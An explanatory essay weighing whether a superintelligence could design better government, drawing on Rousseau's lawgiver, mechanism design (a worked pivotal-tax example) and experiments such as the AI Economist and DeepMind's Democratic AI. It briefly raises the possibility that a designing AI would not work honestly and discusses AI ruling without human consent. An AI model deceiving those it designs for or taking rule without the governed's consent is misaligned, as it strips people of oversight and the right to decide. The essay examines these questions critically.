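# Could a superintelligence design better government, and who can judge whether it is better?

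## The question and the terms it uses

Institutional design means choosing rules to produce some result, given how people will respond to them. Legislators do it when they write an election law, and parents do it when they tell one child to cut the cake and the other to choose a slice. The first child cuts evenly because the other would take the bigger piece. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including research and planning. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that it could design institutions better than people have, and so could design better government. The objection is that a government is only what it does, and that only the people who live under it can judge whether it is good.

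A superintelligence must be extremely capable across many kinds of task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence. A superintelligence could also plan a city's bus routes, find flaws in a draft pensions law and work out who would lobby to keep them.

An institution is a set of rules for how a group makes and carries out decisions, together with the behaviour that keeps those rules in force. A cleaning rota in a shared flat, for example, becomes an institution only when the flatmates mostly do their turns and complain about whoever doesn't. A government is a large cluster of institutions, such as a parliament, courts and a tax office. Its designer, like the person who writes the rota, can choose the rules but not whether people follow them.

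### The claim about design

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, makes the optimistic claim that if the most advanced AI systems keep improving, the governance institutions they design will likely someday outperform those designed by humans. The paper covers institutions that govern AI, a narrower subject than government at large, and Caputo offers the forecast as a starting point without much argument for it. Most of the paper is about how to keep such delegation within limits.

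*Building Political Superintelligence* argues that AI, if people shape it well, could make governments more effective, representatives more faithful and institutions more responsive than any that two thousand years of experiments with democracy have produced. But the essay imagines every person on the planet having this intelligence, which is quite different from a single machine designing a state, and it concedes that intelligence alone will not be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* compares the AI in this genre of writing to a philosopher's stone, expected to remove the flaws of human institutions and leave only progress, and judges that the genre is more likely to mislead smart people than to guide public action.

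The claim that a superintelligence could design better government concerns only what it is able to do. It leaves open how to measure whether the new government is better, whether anyone would adopt it, and whether the AI would do the work honestly. It also does not imply that people should give AI lasting control over society's direction. AI companies quarrelled publicly over that prospect in November 2026, after *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic favour it in many cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that it was "absurd" to ascribe to him a wish to surrender human free will (quoted in Lovely, 2026, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*).

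### An objection in two parts

The objection combines two claims. The first is that a government has no value until it acts. A constitution that has never been put into effect has not jailed or fed anyone, so there is nothing in it yet to praise or blame. The second claim, the subjects-only view, is that only the governed, the people who live under a government and must obey its decisions, can judge whether that government is good.

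Even if value comes only with action, that does not determine who may judge it. A demographer who has never visited a country can count its famine deaths. If famine makes a government bad, the demographer then knows something about how bad that country's government is without polling its residents.

If the subjects-only view is right instead, a design might still have value before anyone puts it into practice. An architect's plan for a house is good or bad before the builders arrive, though only the family who will live there can say which. Voters in a referendum on a draft constitution are in the family's position. They judge the plan before the government has done anything, and they may misjudge it.

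The two parts therefore require different things of a superintelligence's draft. If a design has value only once it is put into practice, the draft needs a trial, and anyone with good instruments can measure the result. If the subjects-only view holds, the draft needs a verdict from the governed, which could come before any trial. Neither part implies that the AI would design badly. Even if both are true, citizens could judge, twenty years later, that the AI's government was better than any that humans had drafted. To conclude that a superintelligence could not design better government, a critic needs a further premise, such as that nobody, however intelligent, can forecast what the governed will say.

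In political theory, the objection is closest to aggregative democracy, a school of thought on which political power is legitimate only if decisions fairly satisfy the preferences of those subject to them. In *The Perfect Politician*, a chapter on automating politics, Lechterman describes how software might infer those preferences from people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, so that no official would need to ask citizens anything. The writer Jamie Susskind calls this arrangement data democracy. Lechterman notes that doom-scrolling and impulse-buying may reveal people's vices better than their values. The subjects-only view is stricter than aggregative democracy because it requires the governed to judge their government, not just to supply data about their preferences.

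### Good government and the right to govern

Legitimacy is the standing that makes it permissible for a government to rule, which is a separate matter from how well it rules. A passenger who pushes a city bus driver out of the seat has no right to drive the bus, even if he drives the route faster and more smoothly than the driver did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats legitimacy as a virtue both of institutions and of the decisions people make within them. It reports that some philosophers connect legitimacy with the creation of political authority, while others connect it with the justification of authority that already exists.

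Political authority is the right to issue commands that others have a duty to obey. When the traffic lights fail at a junction, a pedestrian may direct the cars well, and drivers may be wise to follow, but only a police officer's signal puts them under a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes authority from political power. A mugger, for example, has power over the victim but no authority. According to the encyclopedia, a government with full authority is justified in issuing orders and enforcing them by coercion, can impose duties on its subjects by issuing those orders, and has a right to rule that corresponds to those duties. Theorists disagree about which of these elements is central.

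Instrumentalism and proceduralism differ on how much good results contribute to the right to govern. Instrumentalism is the view that results alone justify a political system, while proceduralism is the view that how people make decisions matters in itself. If five colleagues have lunch together every Friday and one of them reliably picks better places than the group does by voting, an instrumentalist would let her pick every week, but a proceduralist might put up with some worse lunches to keep the vote.

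Lechterman explains that instrumentalists defend democratic states by their record, which includes respect for human rights, peaceful settlement of conflicts and prosperity. Proceduralists think democracy has value whatever its record. One influential version of their argument appeals to social equality, on the grounds that unequal power implies some people are wiser or worthier than others. An instrumentalist who accepts that a superintelligence could produce better government has therefore conceded much more than a proceduralist who accepts this, but the concession alone does not settle whether better results would give an AI the right to rule.

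The subjects-only view is independent of the dispute between instrumentalists and proceduralists. An instrumentalist can hold it if they think only the governed can report the results that count, and a proceduralist can reject it if they think people should have a vote even on questions that outsiders judge better.

### Drafting, advising and ruling

An AI might do three quite different jobs in government, and a person can welcome it in one and fear it in another.

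A superintelligence might draft rules that people then adopt, amend or reject. Existing AI systems already do this. According to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the first law written entirely by an AI passed in Brazil in 2023.

A superintelligence might advise those who govern, setting out options and forecasting consequences while officials make the decisions. The French government built a model to help its parliament consider amendments. In Caputo's example, AI companies must set thresholds for when a system's risks call for a comprehensive evaluation. An AI could do the technical research and propose a threshold, and an accountable human could still decide whether to accept it. Advising differs from drafting mainly in that an adviser stays on for later decisions, and officials may come to rely on it.

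A superintelligence might instead rule, making decisions that bind people with no further human step. Lechterman imagines a pure case, the "algocrat", which has read everything that exists in digital form and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It would learn what citizens want from votes or data, then decide for itself when those wants were relevant and which deserved weight.

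Several proposals fall between these jobs. A chatbot named Alisa ran against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built a similar would-be politician called SAM. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do an elected official's work unsupervised, since much of that work is bargaining with colleagues, managing staff and sitting on committees. The physicist César Hidalgo would give every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's inputs, and have the bots negotiate to design and approve legislation. Because Hidalgo's bots would approve laws as well as draft them, they would have a share in ruling, even though each would act on its owner's behalf.

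Surveys tend not to distinguish between drafting, advising and ruling. Lechterman reports that in a 2021 global survey by researchers at IE University, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Politicians do all three jobs, so a respondent who wanted less corrupt drafting could give the same answer as one who wanted an algocrat to rule.

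In practice, the line between advising and ruling depends on what people do with the advice. An official who signs every recommendation without reading it lets the adviser rule. The claim that a superintelligence could design better institutions applies most directly to drafting, and drawing conclusions about ruling from it requires further argument.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

Political philosophers distinguished skill in design from the right to decide long before computers existed. The clearest case is Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), which holds that sovereignty is the exercise of the general will, the will of the people as a whole directed at their common good, and that the people cannot give sovereignty away. That leaves the practical problem of who writes the laws in the first place.

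Rousseau opens "The Legislator", the seventh chapter of Book II of *The Social Contract*, with the qualifications a lawgiver would need. Discovering the rules best suited to a nation would take a superior intelligence that sees all human passions and feels none of them. It would know human nature thoroughly but have no kinship with it. It would be willing to look after our happiness even though its own did not depend on it, and it would have the patience to work in one century for a reward in the next. Rousseau concludes, "It would take gods to give men laws." Much of this list concerns motive. A superintelligence would by definition have the understanding Rousseau wants, but the definition does not guarantee disinterest or goodwill.

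Rousseau ranks the lawgiver's work above the ruler's. He compares the lawgiver to an engineer who invents a machine, and the prince to the mechanic who sets it up and runs it. He also says that whoever founds a people's institutions must feel able to change human nature, turning individuals who are each complete and solitary into parts of a larger whole, until no citizen can do anything without the rest. If founding involves this, the laws will make later citizens different from those who first voted on them.

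Rousseau holds the lawgiver in this high regard but gives the office no power. It is neither a magistracy nor a share in sovereignty, and it has no place in the constitution it creates. He argues that no one should command both the people and the laws, because the laws would then serve the lawgiver's passions and prolong the lawgiver's injustices. He cites Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's constitution, who resigned the throne before giving Sparta its laws. Most Greek towns had foreigners draw up their laws, some Italian republics copied them, and Geneva, Rousseau's birthplace, did the same and benefited. Rome gave both powers to the same people and was nearly destroyed. Even there, the decemvirs, the board of ten who drew up the city's early code, told the people that no proposal could become law without the people's consent.

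This account is thin as history, and some of it is legend. Hill (2015), in *Founding and Re-Founding*, traces Rousseau's interest in founders to his Genevan upbringing and his reading of the "quasi-mythical histories" of ancient city-states, where heroic lawgivers had an accepted place. Rousseau had a chance to try the role in 1764, when a Corsican envoy invited him to be the wise man who would help the newly independent island. He later wrote proposals for reforming Poland's government, but he did not hold power in either country.

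The argument, which does not depend on the examples, is that whoever drafts the laws has no right to enact them, and the people could not hand over that right even if they wanted to. Only the general will can bind individuals, and nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. The vote therefore makes the law binding and provides the only assurance that the draft was what the general will required. The drafter's skill cannot replace the vote, because even the most brilliant draft is still the product of one person's will.

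Rousseau's position resembles the subjects-only view, but he has a low opinion of the voters' insight. He thinks the wise cannot translate their ideas into popular language. Each person likes only the plan that suits his own interest, and struggles to see what he would gain from the sacrifices that good laws demand. To appreciate such laws in advance, people would already have to be what the laws are going to make them. Rousseau gives the governed the decision but doubts that they can follow the reasons for it. He also admits that the lawgiver's task combines two things that seem incompatible, an undertaking beyond human powers and "an authority that is no authority" to carry it out.

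Rousseau's solution is religion. The founders of nations could use neither force nor reason, so they credited their own wisdom to the gods to get people to obey freely. He thinks this lasts only if the founder really is wise. Anyone can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear, and may gather a band of fools that way, but the following soon falls apart. As proof that wisdom lasts, he cites the laws of the Jews and of Islam, both still in force many centuries after their founders. But people can't see whether a law will last when they have to vote on it. They vote freely on a draft whose reasons they cannot follow, after its author has persuaded them by other means. The free vote is Rousseau's safeguard against the lawgiver, and it is weakest where the gap in understanding is widest. The gap between human voters and a superintelligence would be wider than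 any he had in view.

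## How a superintelligence could improve the design of institutions

Mechanism design is the economic theory of how to choose rules for people who will respond in their own interest. It breaks the designer's work into steps, and greater intelligence would help more with some steps than with others. The Nobel Prize website's *Mechanism design theory* describes the field as a search for the best rules for attaining a given objective, such as social welfare, profit, a fair allocation or a sound environment. The theory takes the objective as given, so two equally skilled designers with different objectives would write different rules.

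### From an objective to a result

Suppose three residents of a building, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are deciding whether to build a shared gym that costs 90. The gym is worth 70 to Ana, 20 to Ben and 10 to Cleo. The total is 100, so the gym is worth 10 more than it costs.

The designer begins with an objective, such as building the gym whenever its total value exceeds its cost. The residents hold private information. For example, only Ana knows that the gym is worth 70 to her. The designer then sets rules. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field in 1960, defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Under these rules, people choose the messages that serve them best, and the designer compares the result with the objective.

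An obvious rule is to ask all three what the gym is worth to them, build it if the answers add up to at least 90, and charge each person in proportion to their answer. If everyone is honest, Ana pays 63. But if Ana says 61 instead of 70, the total is 91, so the gym is still built and she pays only about 60. Ben and Cleo have the same incentive to understate, and if all three do, the total can fall below 90 and they lose the gym. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no rule could fully solve this problem for public goods, which everyone can use once they exist. Hurwicz later called a mechanism incentive-compatible if honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others do, a condition the obvious rule fails to meet.

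A designer comparing every possible rule would face an enormous list of auctions, committees, vetoes and bargaining rounds. The revelation principle shortens this list because a simpler rule, under which people report their private information and have no reason to lie, could produce any result that people reach by acting in their own interest under another set of rules.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an example from *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Academy's version for the public, in which Erika may sell a piano to Peter. Suppose each knows only that the other's valuation could be anything from 0 to 1,200 dollars. They name prices at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika asks for more than her true valuation, and Peter bids less than his. If she values the piano at 300 and he values it at 750, then in the pattern of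 behaviour that the Academy works out, she asks for 500, he bids 600, and they trade at 550. A broker could instead ask for their true valuations and make the same adjustments for them. Erika would say 300, Peter would say 750, and they would again trade at 550. Neither would gain by lying, because a lie would only lead the broker to enter a price that Erika or Peter could have named before and chose not to.

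The broker reproduces bad results as faithfully as good ones. If Peter valued the piano at 540, he would bid 460 and there would be no sale with or without the broker, even though the piano is worth 240 more to him than to Erika. The principle lets designers search only among rules that reward honest answers, then translate the best one back into a realistic institution. However, honest reporting may be only one of several stable patterns of behaviour. Even the piano auction has infinitely many, and in the worst of them nobody gains anything from trade.

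### The gym and the pivotal tax

If the residents split the cost equally, each pays 30. Ana then gains 40 from the gym, Ben loses 10 and Cleo loses 20, so a majority vote rejects it by two to one, although her gain exceeds their combined losses. This happens because the vote gives a passionate supporter and a mild opponent equal weight, which Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting* calls a serious defect. Ana could offer to pay her neighbours for their support, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate how much they object to the cost.

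The economist Edward Clarke published a better rule in 1971, now known as the pivotal or Clarke tax. Tideman and Tullock explain how it works in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976). Each resident says how much they would pay to get their way, and the side with the larger total wins. Anyone who changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the net loss this imposes on the others. Here Ana offers 40 for the gym, while Ben offers 10 and Cleo 20 against it. The gym wins by 40 to 30. Without Ana it would have lost by 30 to 0, so she pays a tax of 30 in addition to the 30 she pays as her share of the cost. Ben and Cleo pay no tax because neither changed the outcome.

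Ana has no reason to lie, because the size of her tax depends only on what Ben and Cleo say. She would still pay 30 if she offered 400, and if she offered 25, she would lose a gym that leaves her 10 better off after the tax.

Tideman and Tullock say the group must waste the tax money or give it to outsiders. If the residents shared it instead, at 10 each, Ben could raise his share to 13 by claiming to be 19 worse off with the gym, not 10, which would raise Ana's tax to 39. If Cleo also exaggerated by 9, the opposition would total 48 and the gym would lose. But if nobody gets the money back, the gym leaves Ana 10 better off, Ben 10 worse off and Cleo 20 worse off, so the group ends 20 worse off than if it had built nothing.

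Some of the money can go back safely if each person's refund depends only on what the others report. *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Guo, 2023) gives a refund formula for three people. Applied to the gym, it returns about 7 to Ben and 8 to Cleo, which together make up half of Ana's tax. The group is still 5 worse off than without the gym.

A designer who knew the three values could do without the tax and charge Ana 62, Ben 19 and Cleo 9. Those charges cover the cost exactly and leave everyone better off.

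| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no gym | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivotal tax, money wasted | +10 | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| Pivotal tax with Guo's refunds | +10 | −3.3 | −11.7 | −5 |
| Charges of 62, 19 and 9 | +8 | +1 | +1 | +10 |

The gain in the last row comes from knowing what the governed want, not from a cleverer formula. The designer can't get that knowledge just by asking. If Ana knew her answer would set her charge, she would say less than 70.

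The waste matters less in large groups. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if American citizens set the whole federal budget this way, the taxes would total about $2,000, or a thousandth of a penny per person, because each vote would change the size of the budget only slightly. But the equal split would still hurt people like Ben and Cleo, and a smaller tax on Ana would not help them.

### Learning what people want without relying on their word

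Tideman and Tullock also suggested that the group appoint an official to set everyone's share of the cost in advance, by predicting what the project is worth to each person. The group would dock the official's pay in proportion to the pivotal taxes that followed. Rough predictions would help. If the official set shares of 55, 22 and 13, Ana would gain 15 before tax, Ben would lose 2 and Cleo would lose 3. Ana's tax would fall from 30 to 5, and the group would end up 5 better off. The official could use "advanced econometric methods", but not a person's own past votes, because people would then vote dishonestly to lower their future shares.

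A superintelligence would be a natural candidate for this official's job. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009) describes an experiment which indicates that the job might need little accuracy. Ten participants had their brains scanned while each saw an assigned value, high or low, for an imaginary public good. They then reported a value, and software later guessed from each scan whether the assigned value had been high or low. Each participant's charge depended on both the report and the guess, with a penalty when the two disagreed.

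The researchers told participants that the software interpreting their brain scans was right about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Participants still reported their values honestly in nearly every round. The groups achieved 93% of the gain that a fully informed government could have produced. The best possible rule that relied on reports alone, covered its costs and left people free to stay out would have achieved 23%. Everyone could expect to gain by taking part, so the whole group had a reason to support the rule being tested. According to Krajbich and colleagues, any signal known to carry information about people's values could replace the brain scan.

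The experiment was easier than any real decision because there were only two levels of value, and the experimenters had assigned them. The software never had to work out what a gym or a road is worth to somebody. The rule also fails if people can tamper with the signal. An AI might infer from shopping records that Ana likes exercise, but if she learns that the records affect her charge, she can pay for her running shoes in cash. In Caltech's account of the work, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagines scanning a random sample of people instead of holding a vote on a new highway. Someone who strictly holds the subjects-only view would not accept that substitution.

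### Searching, testing and revising

In a case like the gym, a superintelligence could probably contribute most by learning more about people's values. It could also help with other steps, starting with the search for rules. People have made slow progress on the refund problem, for example. By 2012 researchers had found the best possible refunds for three people, but not for four. They measured a rule by the share of the best possible total that a group is guaranteed to keep, whatever its members' values are. For four people they gradually raised that share from about 0.33 to 0.625, while theory suggested a ceiling of about 0.67. Guo's neural networks then reached the ceiling for four people and for five.

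*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) settles another open question by proving that the waste can shrink to a vanishing share of the total as groups grow, whatever values people hold. Guo posed the problem and the theorem to aim for. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed to find a proof, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then found the method and a first proof. The ideal refund for Ana depends on the total of all reports, but the rule may not use her own. The method replaces her report with one drawn from the other residents, averaged over all the possible draws. It then estimates the error this introduces, then the error in that estimate, and so on.

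This is new knowledge about institutions, and an AI found the central idea, but the result is still far from a usable rule. For a million people, the formula in Guo's proof guarantees only about a quarter of the best possible total, while an older rule guarantees half. The new guarantee would be higher only in populations far larger than the Earth's.

A more capable designer could also predict how people will respond to a rule. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model writes hospital policies as short computer programs, and a simulation scores each policy by how it performs once healthcare providers adapt to it. A policy that seems good but is easy to game gets a low score before any hospital tries it. The scores are reliable only to the extent that the simulated providers respond as real ones would.

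A designer can find loopholes by applying the same skill to people who are trying to beat the rules. The pivotal tax, for example, has a serious loophole. If Ben and Cleo agree in advance that each will claim to be 50 worse off with the gym, they outvote Ana by 100 to 40. Either one's 50 would beat Ana's 40 without the other's, so neither changes the outcome alone and neither pays any tax. Tideman and Tullock admit that coalitions can exploit their process, as they can every other voting method. A designer who found this loophole early could change the rule or ban such agreements.

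In the talk *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposes using AI to find tax loopholes before they become law and to expose clauses that someone has slipped into a bill to benefit one company. He also expects AI to help people find new ways around tax and financial rules. A legislature would therefore benefit only if it searched its drafts before those people did and fixed what it found.

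Revising rules faster would help with the remaining loopholes. Schneier imagines a court telling the investor Peter Thiel that a retirement account was never meant to shelter $5 billion from tax, and collecting the money. But people reveal less when they expect the rules to change in response. Economists who study regulated monopolies call this the ratchet effect. A firm that shows it can cut its costs this year may face a lower price cap next year, so it has a reason to stay inefficient. Ana would have a similar reason to hide her enthusiasm for the gym if the residents planned to vote on a swimming pool next. To keep people from hiding such information, a designer that revises rules quickly would sometimes have to promise not to use what it has learned.

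### The case its advocates make

Caputo predicts that AI-designed institutions will likely someday outperform human ones, because governance is largely research, analysis and writing, all of which AI systems already do. Caputo adds that people may be able to learn more about why an AI acted as it did than about why a human official did, which would make expert bodies easier to oversee. Both points depend on AI becoming more capable, and the second also depends on research into AI's inner workings.

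*The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (Bartlett, 2016) makes a blunter version of this argument. Bartlett argues that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once and cannot grasp a world of nearly 200 countries as a connected whole. They also have vested interests and poor control over their emotions. The essay is careless with evidence, and its table of American presidents' IQs comes from the "Lovenstein Institute", an internet hoax. The point about memory and complexity does not depend on the table. The claim that AI would be free of vested interests is much weaker, because companies with their own interests own the AI systems.

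The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall makes a more developed proposal in *Building Political Superintelligence*. Hall compares AI to the printing press, arguing that the press made information widely available and AI makes it easier to find, analyse and understand. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see more clearly, weigh trade-offs, "contest power, and act more effectively". The newsletter Import AI (2026) points out that the idea covers AI companies and political institutions as well as the technology.

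Hall divides the work into three layers. In the information layer, AI helps voters and governments understand what is going on. Hall cites research on American newspapers, which found that voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder where local coverage was heavier. Current AI can also mislead. When Hall's lab asked AI models how a left-leaning voter in Japan should vote, the models recommended the Communist Party. They could read the party's newspaper, but Japan's main news outlets had blocked them from their articles.

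In the representation layer, each citizen has an AI agent that follows politics on their behalf. It might sit through school board meetings, comment on draft regulations, claim benefits the citizen has overlooked and suggest how to vote. In *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), Hall says that small and fairly extreme minorities capture local government because most people are too busy to attend meetings. If everyone had an agent there, those minorities would lose some of their advantage. In mechanism-design terms, the agents make it easier for people to send messages, but they don't make the messages honest. Ben's agent could understate how much he values the gym as easily as Ben could.

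In experiments, Hall found that these agents' stated political attitudes shifted after long stretches of tedious work, and that small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse their voting advice. The governance layer deals with a larger worry, that the companies running the agents can alter them at any time. Hall wants AI companies to be bound by constitutions that outside bodies can enforce, and suggests that companies, researchers, governments and civil society negotiate the terms at a convention. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and two other technology organisations.

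### Conflict and power

Critics can reply that governments have never lacked good designs. Clarke published the pivotal tax more than fifty years ago, and legislatures still decide by majority vote. On this view, governments fail because people want incompatible things and the powerful prefer the rules that made them powerful. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences accepts in part, noting that people with the power to choose an institution may not choose an efficient one, and that we should expect their choice to reflect their own interests. Schneier on Security adds that the rich use their influence to keep useful loopholes open. Hall concedes that many political problems come from "conflicts of values and positions that no amount of intelligence can undo".

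The advocates have a good answer to conflicts in which everyone could gain but no one has seen how. If Ana, Ben and Cleo voted on the pivotal tax for the gym, Ben and Cleo would reject it because it leaves them worse off. All three would vote for charges of 62, 19 and 9. Their apparent conflict of interest came partly from a failure to find the right charges, which better information would fix.

Some historical evidence suggests that rules matter even among people who disagree. English villages drained marshes and enclosed open fields much earlier than French villages, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests this was partly because French villages required unanimous consent and English ones did not. The difference in rules may partly explain why English farming grew more productive than French farming between 1600 and 1800. But a village without a unanimity rule can overrule people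 who object, so the example supports the idea that design affects output but doesn't show that everyone gained.

Hall argues that AI can help people contest power. Some power depends on other people's inattention, and AI agents that monitor constantly would weaken it. Hall also suggests making it in AI companies' interest to share power. The first company to accept credible outside oversight would set the standard for its rivals, and a company could promise to accept outside review if its competitors do the same, as states do in arms control. Hall admits that companies have weak incentives to limit themselves, and that government threats, competition and public demand are each currently too weak to force them to.

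The gym example also shows that better design can do little when one person has the power to decide alone. Suppose Ana chairs the residents' committee and can order the gym built, with the cost split equally. She gains 40, Ben loses 10 and Cleo loses 20. Charges of 62, 19 and 9 would cut her gain to 8, so she has no reason to agree. The gym's total net benefit is only 10, so any plan that keeps Ana's gain at 40 must leave Ben and Cleo 30 worse off between them. No designer, however intelligent, can find charges that all three prefer to Ana's order. Ben and Cleo would have to take away her power to decide alone, and AI agents might help them organise. But Ana can use agents too, and if she owns the company that runs Ben's and Cleo's agents, she may be able to change what those agents do.

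## What AI-designed rules have achieved in experiments

Since 2020, several research groups have had AI systems design rules for small economies and games, then compared those rules with ones written by people. The first large project dealt with income tax, which poses much the same problem as the gym. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, and if it taxes high incomes heavily, some people will work less.

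### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated economy in which four or ten software agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Some agents earned more per house than others. Each agent learned by trial and error to earn as much as it could after tax for as little labour as possible. Another program, the planner, learned what tax rate to set for each income bracket, and the simulation paid the revenue back to the agents in equal shares. The researchers chose the planner's objective, which in some runs was productivity multiplied by equality and in others was a welfare total that gave extra weight to agents with low incomes.

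The researchers compared the planner's taxes with no tax, a version of the American federal rates, and economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives the best rates from how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where each agent decides only once how much to work, the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In the house-building economy with four agents, the planner's taxes produced 8% higher welfare than the formula's and a 12% higher score on productivity times equality. With ten agents in the same layout, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

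The planner did better partly because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest agents earned less even though their incomes were far below that bracket. The planner still outperformed the formula when high earners learned to reduce their total tax by bunching their income into certain years. However, the agents could not hide income, so the experiment did not test how the planner would handle tax evasion.

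*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the project, also tested the AI's taxes on people recruited online. In simulation, these taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the alternatives. With human players, the trade-off was about the same as under Saez's formula, although the AI's taxes scored higher on the welfare measure that favours low incomes. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) add that the original project's plan taxed extra income at over 50% for everyone and at up to 80% for people on lower incomes. They doubt voters would accept this. The simulated workers could not vote, so voter approval did not affect which taxes the AI chose.

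A successor project replaced these agents with language models playing Americans. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers whose incomes and backgrounds matched census data, including a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. A language model set the taxes, and the researchers again chose the welfare measure. The AI's rates raised welfare by 93% over the 2024 federal rates, while a schedule in the style of Saez raised it by 114%. The paper's abstract describes an improvement on Saez, but the AI's taxes raised welfare less than the Saez-style schedules in both direct comparisons. However, the researchers found those schedules by starting from the AI's solution and adjusting it.

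Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect a planner each year. In an economy of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other and left the third about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose sharply when a good planner won but drifted under a poor one.

### The Democratic AI game

In these tax projects, the researchers decided what made a tax good. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind left more of that decision to the people who would live under the rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI to design a rule that players of an investment game would vote for.

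Four people play the game for ten rounds. In each round, one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, receive equal amounts, either 10 coins each or fewer, depending on the group. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back. The group gains from the contribution but the contributor loses, so each player does best by keeping everything and living off the others. The researchers considered three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the tail players receive 2 coins each and put in both, while the head player puts in 5 of 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the round ends like this:

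| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player ends with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is the best of the three for the tail players, as long as the head player keeps contributing. But the head player would have ended with 10 coins by contributing nothing, leaving the tail players with 3.2 each. When 756 people played under these rules, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule, but the libertarian rule left the players very unequal. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute but head players did not increase their contributions. A popular rule therefore had to favour the tail players without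 discouraging the head player from contributing.

### Training a rule to win votes

An AI learning by trial and error needs far more games than people could play, so the researchers first built virtual players. These were neural networks trained on records of real games to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. In pilot games, people's votes had depended mostly on their payouts relative to the coins they started with, so the researchers made the virtual players vote the same way.

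A separate network then designed the rule. In each round, it took in everyone's starting coins and contributions and set each player's share of the fund. The researchers simulated 512 games under this network's rule and 512 under a rival rule, counted the simulated votes, and adjusted the network to win more of them. They did this 10,000 times. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the rival because it had won a tournament among a range of rules that blended the three philosophies. Finally, they stopped adjusting the AI's rule and tested it on new people, whose games they could use to improve the virtual players and start again.

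The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian. It rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. A tail player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well, while a head player who gave 2 out of 10 got very little. The researchers had deliberately given the network no memory of earlier rounds, so its rule was simple enough to draw on a chart and put into words.

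### The vote

New players tried the AI's rule for ten rounds and a rival rule for ten rounds, in varying order. They then voted on which to use in a final paid block. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
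| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule from an AI trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The AI's rule had its narrowest win against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where tail players received only 2 coins, it got 47.4% of the vote against that rule, which is too close to 50% to show which one players preferred.

The second AI, trained on virtual players who cared only about their own winnings, paid out mainly to the tail players. Although tail players outnumber the head player three to one in an election, this failed because head players soon stopped contributing and everyone became poorer. The AI trained on real people's games did not make this mistake.

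The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They could remember who had been generous in earlier rounds, while the AI's rule had no record of those rounds. The referees still won fewer votes than the AI's rule, mostly because they gave players with little money too little credit for contributing a large share of it.

In this experiment, the players who lived under the AI-designed rule also judged it, so someone who holds the subjects-only view can accept the result. The players had lived under both rules, though for only ten rounds each, so they were better placed to judge than the citizens in Rousseau's account, who vote on laws whose benefits they cannot yet see.

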